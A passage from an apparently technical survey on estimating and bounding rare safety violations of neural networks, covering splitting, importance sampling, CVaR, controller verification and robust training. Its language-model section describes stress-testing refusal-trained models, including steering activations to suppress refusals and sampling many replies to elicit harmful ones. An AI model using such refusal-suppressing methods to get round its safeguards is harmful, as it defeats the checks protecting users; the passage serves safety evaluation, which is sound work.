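4. **Markov chain moves.** Shift every particle at random many times, in a way that preserves the distribution of x given x > 1. The Metropolis–Hastings rule does this. From x = 1.2, it rejects a proposed move to 0.9, which is below the level, and accepts a move to 1.5 with probability exp((1.2² − 1.5²)/2) = 0.67.
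5. **Repetition.** About 143 of the 1,000 particles now lie above 2. Resample and move them in the same way, and about 59 of the next 1,000 lie above 3. Multiply the three fractions.

The adaptive version chooses each level during the run so that a fixed fraction ρ of the particles survives. With ρ = 0.1, the levels in the running example would be about 1.28, 2.33 and 3, with factors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.135.

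Splitting is not worthwhile for a violation probability as high as 0.00135. With 1,000 particles and 100 moves per particle at each level, it takes about 200,000 evaluations of the network and has a relative error of 16% even if the moves are perfect. Plain sampling would have an error of 6% with the same number of evaluations. Splitting is worthwhile when the probability is 10⁻⁹. With ρ = 0.1 the algorithm needs nine levels, and 10,000 particles with 1,000 moves each per level take about 90 million evaluations. The error is then 9% at best, and plain sampling would need about a thousand times as many evaluations to match it.

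### Splitting on image and collision networks

Webb and colleagues used these settings on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, including the eight for which ten billion random inputs had produced none, and estimated the probability of a violation as zero for the other 328. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

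They then estimated how often uniform noise changes the label of an image. The networks ranged from two hidden layers of 256 neurons to a DenseNet, an image classifier with about two million parameters. Splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare the two. On MNIST digits, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more moves for comparable accuracy.

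Another experiment tracked the violation probability of a digit classifier while a training method made the classifier more robust to small perturbations. The probability fell for perturbations of size 0.2, but for size 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. Computing the training method's own worst-case certificates ran out of memory at both sizes.

If no violations exist, the levels rise without ever reaching the edge of the safe set. The algorithm therefore stops and returns zero once its running product falls below a threshold, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in the training experiment. Webb and colleagues point out that any later estimate would also have been below the threshold. This does not guarantee that v itself is below the threshold. A positive estimate is more informative because it means the algorithm has found violating inputs.

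A score can also lead the particles away from most of the violations. Consider

h(x) = 3 − ½ReLU(−x) − 10·ReLU(x − 4),

with x from N(0,1). The output falls slowly on the left and becomes negative below −6, which has probability 10⁻⁹. On the right it stays at 3 until x = 4 and then drops steeply, becoming negative above 4.3, which has probability 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. With ρ = 0.1, the first level keeps inputs below −1.28 or above 4.06. In almost four runs out of five, none of 10,000 initial particles lies above 4.06. If the moves are short, all the particles then drift to the left, and the algorithm returns about 10⁻⁹, more than 8,000 times too low. A million plain samples would contain about nine violations.

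### Rare outputs of language models

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. If it always outputs the token with the highest logit, it is a deterministic function of the prompt, and the violation probability is defined as before. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study "low probability estimation". They take a model, a formally specified distribution of prompts and a yes-or-no property of the output, and estimate how often the property holds when it holds too rarely for random sampling to measure.

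In the experiments, the property is that a chosen target token has the highest logit. The experiments used three small transformers, the usual architecture of language models, with one, two and four layers. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or English words, in which every token is drawn independently. Running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts per model and distribution provided reference values. The 256 selected target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

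Two of their methods use importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It makes a token more likely if, on average, the gradient indicates that it raises the target's logit. It cannot represent interactions, for example a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the prompt are equal.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) weights whole prompts by exp(target logit/T), where T is an adjustable constant. It reaches likely prompts by a random walk that replaces one token at a time.

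Both methods must find prompts that produce the target token, and this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but we can estimate the hash's probability by treating it as a random number.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n random prompts, without such a search, and records the last internal activation vector for each. A linear map turns this vector into the logits. QLD rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each one into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. It adds every a to every b to make n² artificial vectors and counts how many produce the target token. With 65,536 prompts there are 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting makes the count fast.

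The method treats a and b as independent, although they are only uncorrelated. If x follows N(0,1), then x and |x| are uncorrelated, and their sum exceeds 6 when x > 3, which has probability 0.00135. Treating them as independent gives 0.000022, about 60 times too low. If −|x| replaces |x|, the sum is never positive, but treating the terms as independent gives a probability of 1/4 that it is. The product rule for characteristic functions also fails here because it assumes independence.

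Wu and Hilton found that both importance samplers did better than QLD, and all three methods beat an optimal constant guess. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton's error measure does not work with zeros, so they transformed the estimates with a three-parameter formula fitted to the true probabilities. They used cross-validation to avoid overfitting to individual tokens, but someone auditing a real model would not have the true probabilities needed to fit the formula.

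### Measuring the error of an estimate

Squared error is useless for comparing such methods, because it is close to zero even when the estimate is 10⁻⁷ and the true value is 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This loss depends only on the ratio, penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and is infinite for an estimate of zero.

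Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, generalise it. For a true probability v and an estimate u, their loss is

∫ (t − v)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = v to t = u,

multiplied by v^(α−2) so that the same ratio costs about the same at every level of rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when u = 0, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two cost the same, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With ε = 0 the losses are:

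| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

An optional factor gives more weight to the rarest events. For an audit of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest using it with an α between 3 and 6.

### Splitting in activation space

Splitting needs small random moves, which are awkward in text because tokens are discrete. Parulekar and Liu therefore move the activations instead of the prompts:

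1. Run 65,536 random prompts and record the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Model each rescaled activation as an independent Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal.
4. Use the target token's logit minus the highest other logit as the score. The target becomes the output when the score reaches zero.
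5. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activation vectors and apply adaptive splitting. Each level is the 60th percentile of the current scores, and each particle makes 900 moves per level. The moves drift towards values that are likely under the fitted distribution, and the algorithm rejects any move that falls below the level.

They tested the method on the models and prompt distributions of Wu and Hilton, again with target probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and did not transform the estimates. They fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The table gives the average loss over the eight prompt distributions.

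| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

At α = 1.5, splitting has the lowest loss on two models and nearly ties with QLD on the third. At α = 2, QLD is best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but overestimates are penalised only lightly at α = 2. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and at α = 2 a few severe underestimates dominate its average loss. The importance samplers do badly at both values of α because they often return zero. The size of their loss depends on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero.

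A single prompt distribution can also affect the averages. On the two-layer model at α = 1.5, hexadecimal strings cause the near-tie; over the other seven distributions, splitting averages 19 and QLD averages 52. The reference values are uncertain too. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four occurrences of the target, so the reference has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. Splitting was still ahead on all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 occurrences, or probabilities of about 1 to 5 in 100 million.

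An estimator that tends to overestimate can suit a safety audit, because an overestimate leads engineers to investigate an acceptable model, while an underestimate may lead them to release one that violates the chance constraint. QLD tends to overestimate, but its output is not an upper bound. At α = 2, the loss from an overestimate is at most about 20, since the estimate cannot exceed 1 and the true values are at least 10⁻⁹. QLD's average losses of 2,017 and 857 must therefore come from estimates that were far too low.

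The fitted distribution is the main weakness of splitting in activation space. The algorithm estimates how often the target would occur if the activations followed that distribution, and nobody knows how far this is from the real probability. Parulekar and Liu varied the heaviness of the tails for 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with their default setting, and 11 were with a normal distribution. Repeating a run does not reveal such errors, because the estimates for a given token typically varied by no more than about 25% between runs, while the errors differed between tokens by factors of about five to more than a thousand. The algorithm may also reach some activation vectors that do not correspond to any prompt.

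Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their method as a diagnostic, not certification. It is also slow, taking almost seven minutes per target token on one of the models, while QLD took 1.3 seconds once the activations were available. They have not tested it on models with more than four layers, on natural prompts or on outputs longer than one token.

### Random replies to a fixed prompt

Deployed chatbots usually sample each token from probabilities computed from the logits, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply or a harmful one. The probability of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt is a different quantity from v(P), for which the prompt is random and determines the output.

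In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another language model judged the replies, and even rare mistakes could inflate these percentages. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The researchers acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

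Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by using importance sampling, where Q is an unsafe version of the same model. They create it by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes refusals less likely. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they mix its token probabilities with those of the original model, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. With 10 to 20 times fewer replies, their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples, which supports the method for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. The paper also gives estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too small to check with 10,000 samples.

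Rewording a request can change the probability of a violation by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 under the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, none of which was meant as an attack. The risk for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk in deployment, where prompts also vary.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of randomness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Each prompt has its own probability e of producing the unwanted behaviour, and they use a small test set to predict the highest e among many future prompts. They transform each e into the score −ln(−ln e). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly linear in that score. They fit a line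 to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

The tests used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, with requests for information about dangerous substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest e among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. In most of the tests, e was the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but only approximates the probability of a useful harmful answer.

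Angell and colleagues replace this approximation with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test, because a random split leaves paraphrases of nearly every request in both parts. Both methods assume that future prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts. The straight line also assumes that the test set reaches far enough into the tail for the approximation to be accurate.

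### Bounds for language models

For a single prompt, bounds can hold with certainty because a language model's exact probability of giving any reply is the product of the reply's token probabilities. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. An activation vector associated with harmful text guides the search. If it guides the search poorly, the bound is looser but still valid.

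With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per prompt, plain sampling found no harmful replies in the main comparisons, so its lower bounds on their probability were zero. Its Clopper–Pearson upper limits ranged from about 0.04 to 0.28. The tree search proved that the probability was positive in almost every case, but its largest lower bound was only about 10⁻⁶. It could therefore show that the probability exceeded 10⁻⁷ in some cases, but never that it exceeded 0.001.

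*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the violation probability by a form of branch and bound. Its algorithm repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished reply by one token and checks each finished reply against the safety property. The lower bound is the total probability of the violating replies found so far, and the upper bound adds the probability of everything still unresolved.

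They applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts per task. On the toxicity task, with replies of at most 32 tokens, they proved that Qwen3-4B's violation probability exceeds 10% on 54 prompts and is at most 10% on 142. The other 104 remained undecided. The average lower and upper bounds for this model were 0.09 and 0.32, a gap far too wide for rare violations, and longer replies would widen it. At a risk level of 10%, 66 random replies without a violation would already give 99.9% confidence that the probability is at most 10%, so the method's main advantage at this level is certainty.

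Wadhwa and colleagues cover random prompts by combining guaranteed bounds for each prompt with a Clopper–Pearson limit over the sampled prompts. With 95% confidence, every model tested leaks a private email address with probability above 10% on at least 42% of the prompts in their adversarial distribution. This certifies that violations are common, but confirming a risk of 10⁻⁶ in the same way would require checking replies that make up all but a millionth of the probability on each prompt, and testing millions of prompts.

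## Choosing and minimising the risk level

Pilipovsky and colleagues end their paper by proposing to optimise the risk level, which means finding the smallest p such that P(f(x) ∈ S) ≥ 1 − p for a given input distribution. For a fixed network, safe set and distribution, this constraint is equivalent to v(P) ≤ p, so the smallest p is the violation probability v(P) itself, which is 0.00135 in the running example. Minimising p is therefore the same task as computing v(P).

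Choosing the risk level becomes an optimisation problem when we have only a bound on v(P) and the bound has adjustable parameters. If L is a certified lower bound on the probability of a safe output, the smallest risk level we can certify is 1 − L. In the running example, f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) with x from N(0,1), linear bound propagation certified only p = 0.159 on [−5, 5] and p = 0.0027 on [−3, 3]. On the asymmetric interval [−5, 3], the lower bound on f is 3(3 − x)/8, which is never negative, so the certified risk is the probability outside the interval, 0.00135, which is almost exactly the true value. We can try as many intervals as we like and keep the best result, because each bound holds with certainty. If the bounds came from samples, we would have to correct for selecting the best one.

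Optimisation also makes sense when the network, the safe set or the input region may change. Minimising v alone is then pointless, since a network that always outputs 3 never violates the property. Safety has to be traded off against another goal, such as accuracy, a small safe set or a large input region.

### The tightest set at a fixed risk

The reverse problem is to fix p and find the tightest set that contains the output with probability at least 1 − p. When the output is a single number Z, the solution is given by a quantile. The quantile of Z at level q is the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ q.

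SAVER, the sampling toolbox of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, handles safe sets of any shape by using the signed distance from an output to the set's edge, which is negative if the output lies inside. The toolbox looks for the 1 − p quantile of this distance, which is the smallest θ such that the signed distance is at most θ with probability at least 1 − p. If θ is positive, the safe set would have to grow by θ in every direction for the network to pass, and if θ is negative, the set could shrink by |θ| and the network would still pass.

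In the running example the signed distance is −f(x), and θ is −1.36 for p = 0.05, −0.67 for p = 0.01 and 0.09 for p = 0.001. The network therefore narrowly fails the strictest of these levels. It would pass if outputs down to −0.09 were acceptable, a margin that the violation probability alone does not give.

One can also fix the permitted violation probability p and enlarge the input region. If x is uniform on [−c, c] with c > 3, the violation probability is (c − 3)/(2c), so the largest permitted c is 3/(1 − 2p). For p = 0.01, this limit is about 3.06, compared with 3 for worst-case safety.

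When a network has several outputs, the shape of the set used to bound them matters. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, search a family of sets, such as balls or half-spaces, for one that contains the output with probability at least 1 − p. If every point of the set is safe, the chance constraint holds. They maximise the lowest safety margin in the set, minus λ times a penalty for its size. A large λ favours a small set that locates the outputs more precisely, while λ = 0 leaves only the safety margin to maximise.

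Locating the outputs first and checking their safety afterwards can fail to prove safety even when every output is safe. Suppose the outputs spread along the line from (−5, 1) to (5, 1), and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least 0. The smallest disc around the line has centre (0, 1) and radius 5. It reaches down to −4, so it doesn't show that the outputs are safe. A disc with centre (0, 14) and radius 13.93 also contains the line, and its lowest point is at 0.07, so every output must be safe. Solving both problems together with a small λ finds discs like this one.

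### Scenario optimisation and the Cauchy test

Anderson and Sojoudi enforce the chance constraint by scenario optimisation: they draw N inputs and find the best set that contains all N outputs. If the problem is convex and the set has n adjustable parameters, the formula in SAVER guarantees a risk of at most p with confidence 1 − δ when

N ≥ (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/δ) + n)/p.

The factor e/(e − 1) is about 1.58. Pilipovsky and colleagues use a looser bound for one parameter, N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/δ) + 1). For p = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives 501 samples, while SAVER's factor gives 396. Both are more than necessary, because with a single parameter the solution is the most extreme sampled output. The calculation behind the zero-violation test then shows that 225 samples are enough, since 0.95²²⁵ is just below 10⁻⁵. The general formulas are useful for sets with several parameters, such as a disc, which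 has three.

Pilipovsky and colleagues tested a later scenario method by Anderson and Sojoudi on one of their small random networks with Cauchy inputs. The task was to find the largest r that the output exceeds with probability at least 95%. The true value was −17.43, and their own characteristic-function method gave −22.67. The scenario method's best result over 500 runs of 501 samples each was −74.99, and its average was −3,297.92.

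The method returns the lowest of 501 outputs, which usually lies near the 0.2% quantile of the output, well below the required 5% quantile. For normally distributed inputs, the difference is small. In the running example, the lowest of 501 outputs is typically about 0, compared with a 5% quantile of 1.36. Under a Cauchy distribution, a tail probability 25 times smaller corresponds to a value roughly 25 times farther out. Extrapolating from −17.43, the lowest of 501 outputs should have a median near −630, and the best of 500 runs should be near −70, close to the reported figure. The average over runs is even worse than the median because the minimum of Cauchy-tailed outputs has no finite mean, so a few extreme runs determine the average. Drawing more samples makes the estimate worse, since the minimum keeps falling.

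The difficulty with heavy tails, which Pilipovsky and colleagues conclude is a bad sign for sampling-based verification, comes from using the minimum output. The seventh-lowest of the 501 outputs satisfies the same guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵, by the binomial formula for order statistics, and would typically lie near −65. With more samples, one can discard a larger share of the extreme outputs and approach −17.43.

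SAVER's Cauchy experiment shows how much this matters. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues started with a ball of radius 20,000 around the origin and tested how far they could shrink it at p = 0.001. The scenario method used 12,510 samples and gave a radius of 16,221. The toolbox's other method estimates the whole cumulative distribution function and bounds the error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It used 3,800,452 samples and gave a radius of 767.

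The smaller ball has a weaker guarantee than the larger one. The estimated distribution function was allowed an error of 0.001, which is as large as p, and the toolbox takes the quantile from the estimate without adding this error. The result therefore certifies only that the risk is at most 0.002. With the same samples, an exact binomial calculation would certify a risk of at most 0.001 for a ball only about 5% larger.

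### Conditional value-at-risk

A quantile shows where the worst cases begin but ignores how bad they are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. Let Z be a loss that is positive exactly when the input violates the property. Then

CVaR_ε(Z) = min over α of { α + E[max(0, Z − α)]/ε }.

The minimising α is the quantile of Z at level 1 − ε. (Some authors label the same quantity with 1 − ε instead of ε.)

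If CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ 0, the violation probability is at most ε. Take the minimising α. There are two cases:

- If α < 0, then max(0, Z − α) is at least −α whenever Z > 0. The expectation is therefore at least −α·P(Z > 0), so 0 ≥ α − α·P(Z > 0)/ε. Dividing by −α, which is positive, gives P(Z > 0) ≤ ε.
- If α ≥ 0, the sum can be at most 0 only if α = 0 and E[max(0, Z)] = 0, so violations have probability zero.

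The converse fails, so CVaR can overestimate the risk. In the running example, take the loss x − 3 and a standard normal input with density φ. The worst fraction ε of inputs lies above the quantile z and has an average loss of φ(z)/ε − 3. This average is 0 at z ≈ 2.69, so CVaR certifies a violation probability of at most ε ≈ 0.0035, about 2.6 times the true value of 0.00135. The worst 0.35% of inputs average 3, although most of them are below 3 and safe.

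The value that CVaR certifies depends on the size of the loss as well as its sign. It is about 0.0025 if we cap the loss at 0.1, and about 0.0017 if we cap it at 0.01. For a Cauchy input, the uncapped CVaR is infinite, so it gives no guarantee. This sensitivity to size is desirable if large violations are worse than small ones, for instance when the loss measures how deeply a vehicle enters a forbidden area. If all violations are equally bad, the sensitivity only loosens the bound.

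CVaR remains popular because it is convex in the loss, which makes it much easier to minimise than a probability. It also has a worst-case version for when the input distribution is uncertain.

### Several requirements and repeated use

Anderson and Sojoudi treat a safe set with several inequalities one inequality at a time. The union bound can then limit the total risk, because the probability that at least one inequality fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. With a total risk level of 0.01 and ten inequalities, it is enough to prove that each fails with probability at most 0.001. The bound is exact if no two inequalities can fail on the same input. If all ten fail on the same inputs, the true risk is a tenth of the bound.

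The shares can be unequal, but this often helps very little. Suppose two normally distributed quantities have standard deviations 1 and 3, each needs a safety margin, and the total risk is 0.01. Equal shares require margins that add up to 10.30. The best division gives 0.0023 to the first and 0.0077 to the second, which reduces the total to 10.10, a saving of 2%. The saving is small because normal quantiles change slowly at such small probabilities.

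Risk also accumulates over time. If each use has an independent violation probability of 0.00135, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 uses is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The risk level per use therefore has to be set according to the number of uses. To keep the probability of any violation in 1,000 uses below 1%, p must be at most about 0.00001. To meet this level, the network in the running example would need an output of 4.27 − ReLU(x). A sampling test would need about 691,000 samples without a violation to establish this level at δ = 0.001.

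The 74% can be wrong if the inputs depend on each other. If all 1,000 inputs are identical, the probability of any violation is still 0.00135, but if one input causes a violation, all of them do. The expected number of violations is 1.35 whether the inputs are independent or identical. The union bound holds under any dependence, so dividing the total risk by the number of uses always keeps the probability of any violation at or below that total.

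### Risk in closed loop

When a network controls a vehicle, its outputs influence its later inputs. A single distribution P for all inputs is then hard to justify, and the violation probability has to be defined over a whole run.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounded this probability for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. The networks are loosely based on the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems and have five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A violation is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The starting point is 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the network gives new advice every second.

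The method divides the possible situations into cells and works as follows:

1. A worst-case verifier determines which advisories the network could give somewhere in each cell.
2. Cells that contain a near collision at time zero get a risk of 1.
3. For every other cell and possible advisory, a model of the aircraft gives a few possible accelerations with their probabilities. The algorithm assigns each outcome the highest risk among the cells it could reach, and averages these risks.
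4. The cell gets the highest average over its possible advisories. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 until the risks stop changing.

For example, suppose an advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells these outcomes can reach have risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, respectively. The average risk, weighted by probability, is 0.031. If a second possible advisory gives 0.026, the cell's risk is still 0.031, the larger of the two.

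Large cells make this far too pessimistic, because the error grows at every step back in time. Katz and colleagues first tried a simplified version in which the other aircraft always starts with a descent of 90 feet per second. With 340,000 cells the bound was 1.0. Splitting the cells whose successors had very different risks lowered it to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.0305 with 8.9 million. Also splitting cells where the choice of advisory mattered lowered it to 0.0268 with 12 million.

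The full version took about ten days on nine processor cores and guaranteed a near-collision probability below 0.0605. This bound holds for the worst starting situation in the model, so it needs no assumption about how often each situation occurs. But it depends on the assumed accelerations, including a 20% chance per second that the pilot's aircraft accelerates against the advice. The probability is per encounter, and most flights have no such encounter.

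In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead sample whole runs. They assign each run one loss, based on how close the vehicle came to breaking its requirement at any time. They compute upper limits on value-at-risk, a quantile of the loss, and on CVaR. The limit on CVaR requires a known maximum loss, because a huge but very rare loss could raise CVaR without appearing in the sample.

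Six controllers were trained to steer a small racing car through a corridor using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Each controller drove 50,000 simulated runs per lidar model. With the idealised lidar used in training, the limit on the 90% quantile was negative for all six, which certifies with 95% confidence that at most 10% of runs violate the requirement. With two more realistic lidar models, one with missing beams and one learned from real measurements, the limits were positive for all six, and more than 8% of the sampled runs violated the requirement.

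The ranking of the controllers also changed. The controller with the lowest risk on the idealised lidar had the highest value-at-risk on the learned model, and the best controller on the learned model had been fifth of six on the idealised lidar. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the risk rises by at most Δ if the trajectories of the two systems never differ by more than Δ. Between the two realistic lidar models, the largest observed differences were 2.6 to 2.9, while the risks were around 0.1, so the theorem gave no useful limit. The simulated risk carried over better in a second study, where an underwater vehicle followed a pipeline and controllers with a higher risk in a simplified model also had a higher risk in a detailed simulator.

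### Why the violation indicator cannot guide training

Training usually uses the gradient of a loss to change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on a sample. Under a chance constraint, training must instead control the share of sampled inputs that violate the property. Each input counts as 1 if it violates the property and 0 if it doesn't, and a slight change in the parameters almost never changes that value, so the gradient of the share is zero almost everywhere.

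In the running example, suppose the constant is a trainable parameter b, so the network is b − ReLU(x). The true violation probability 1 − Φ(b) falls smoothly as b rises. The violation rate in a sample stays constant until b passes the next sampled input, so its derivative is zero between sampled inputs and can't guide changes to b.

Training methods therefore replace the indicator with a surrogate whose gradient is informative. Suppose the task favours a small b, so the goal is to find the smallest b with v ≤ 0.01. The table shows the results of imposing different conditions, using x − b as the loss where a condition needs one.

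| Condition | Smallest b | Resulting v |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss at most 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| v ≤ 0.01, solved exactly | 2.33 | 0.01 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% at most 0 | 2.67 | 0.0038 |
| Entropic value-at-risk at 1% at most 0 | 3.03 | 0.0012 |
| Linear bound on [−5, 5] certifies v ≤ 0.01 | 3.66 | 0.00012 |
| No violation anywhere on [−5, 5] | 5 | 0.0000003 |

Entropic value-at-risk is an upper bound on CVaR, computed from the average of exp(tZ) with the t > 0 that gives the tightest bound. All conditions below the exact one guarantee the risk level, but they require a larger b than necessary. The average loss gives no guarantee here, because many safe inputs can offset the violations.

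### Probabilistically robust learning

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) applied CVaR to image classifiers. Each training image has its own distribution of random perturbations, and the aim is for the network to classify the image correctly under all but a fraction p of them. The algorithm draws perturbations of each image and adjusts a threshold α until a fraction p of the losses lie above it. It then updates the network using only the losses above α.

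This target counts the images whose own violation probability exceeds p, whereas v(P) is the average violation probability over all images and perturbations. An average of 0.001 could mean that every image fails on 0.1% of perturbations, or that one image in a thousand always fails.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the method had the best score for p = 0.01:

| Training method | Correct without noise | Correct for at least 99% of perturbations | Correct under attack |
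|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each image and trains on it. CVaR training gives almost no protection against such perturbations, because it uses random ones, whose effects largely cancel out across the pixels. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers separating two normally distributed classes. The accuracy lost to robustness shrinks to zero as the dimension grows for any fixed p > 0, but not for p = 0.

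### Whether specialised training is better

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and reached a different conclusion. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to random perturbations more than the methods designed for that purpose, but those methods kept better accuracy on unperturbed images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

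Part of the disagreement may come from how each study counts errors. In Robey and colleagues' table, an image that the network gets wrong without noise also counts as a failure under noise. At p = 0.01, the adversarially trained network keeps about 97.7% of the correct answers it gives without noise and the CVaR-trained one keeps 94.4%, so adversarial training does better when the same data are counted this way. The table's count suits a user who needs correct answers, while the percentage kept measures only how much damage the noise does.

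*It begins with a boundary* (2023) modifies the problem for binary classifiers and studies whether optimal solutions exist. Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which learning with p > 0 takes no more data than ordinary learning, while learning with p = 0 takes far more. But *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that some families that are learnable in the ordinary sense are not learnable under the probabilistic target if the learner must choose a classifier from the same family. Replacing the abrupt threshold at p with a gradually changing loss makes them learnable.

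The newest method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), starts from a lower bound on the probability that the label survives random noise. It expresses the bound through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. One is the distribution of the noise, and the other favours inputs that the network misclassifies. Written out, the bound is Markov's inequality for the average loss. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because the correct label has a probability of at most ½. Hence

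v ≤ (average loss under the noise)/0.693.

Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the average loss under random noise, which is an old technique. Certifying v ≤ 0.01 this way requires an average loss below 0.007.

The algorithm differs from this theory. It generates misleading inputs by random search and trains on them, with slightly less weight on those with the highest loss. The suggested weighting is so weak that two inputs whose losses differ by 10 receive weights that differ by only 1%, so the algorithm is close to adversarial training with randomised attacks.

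The algorithm improves robustness to noise. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two networks, 80.6% of predictions survived the strongest noise tested, compared with 78.8% for the best alternative. But accuracy under a standard attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Adding the weighting, which is the theory's main contribution to the algorithm, changed the share of predictions that survived the strongest noise by 0.8, 2.9, −0.05 and 3.1 percentage points across four combinations of network and dataset.

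### Meeting the constraint after training

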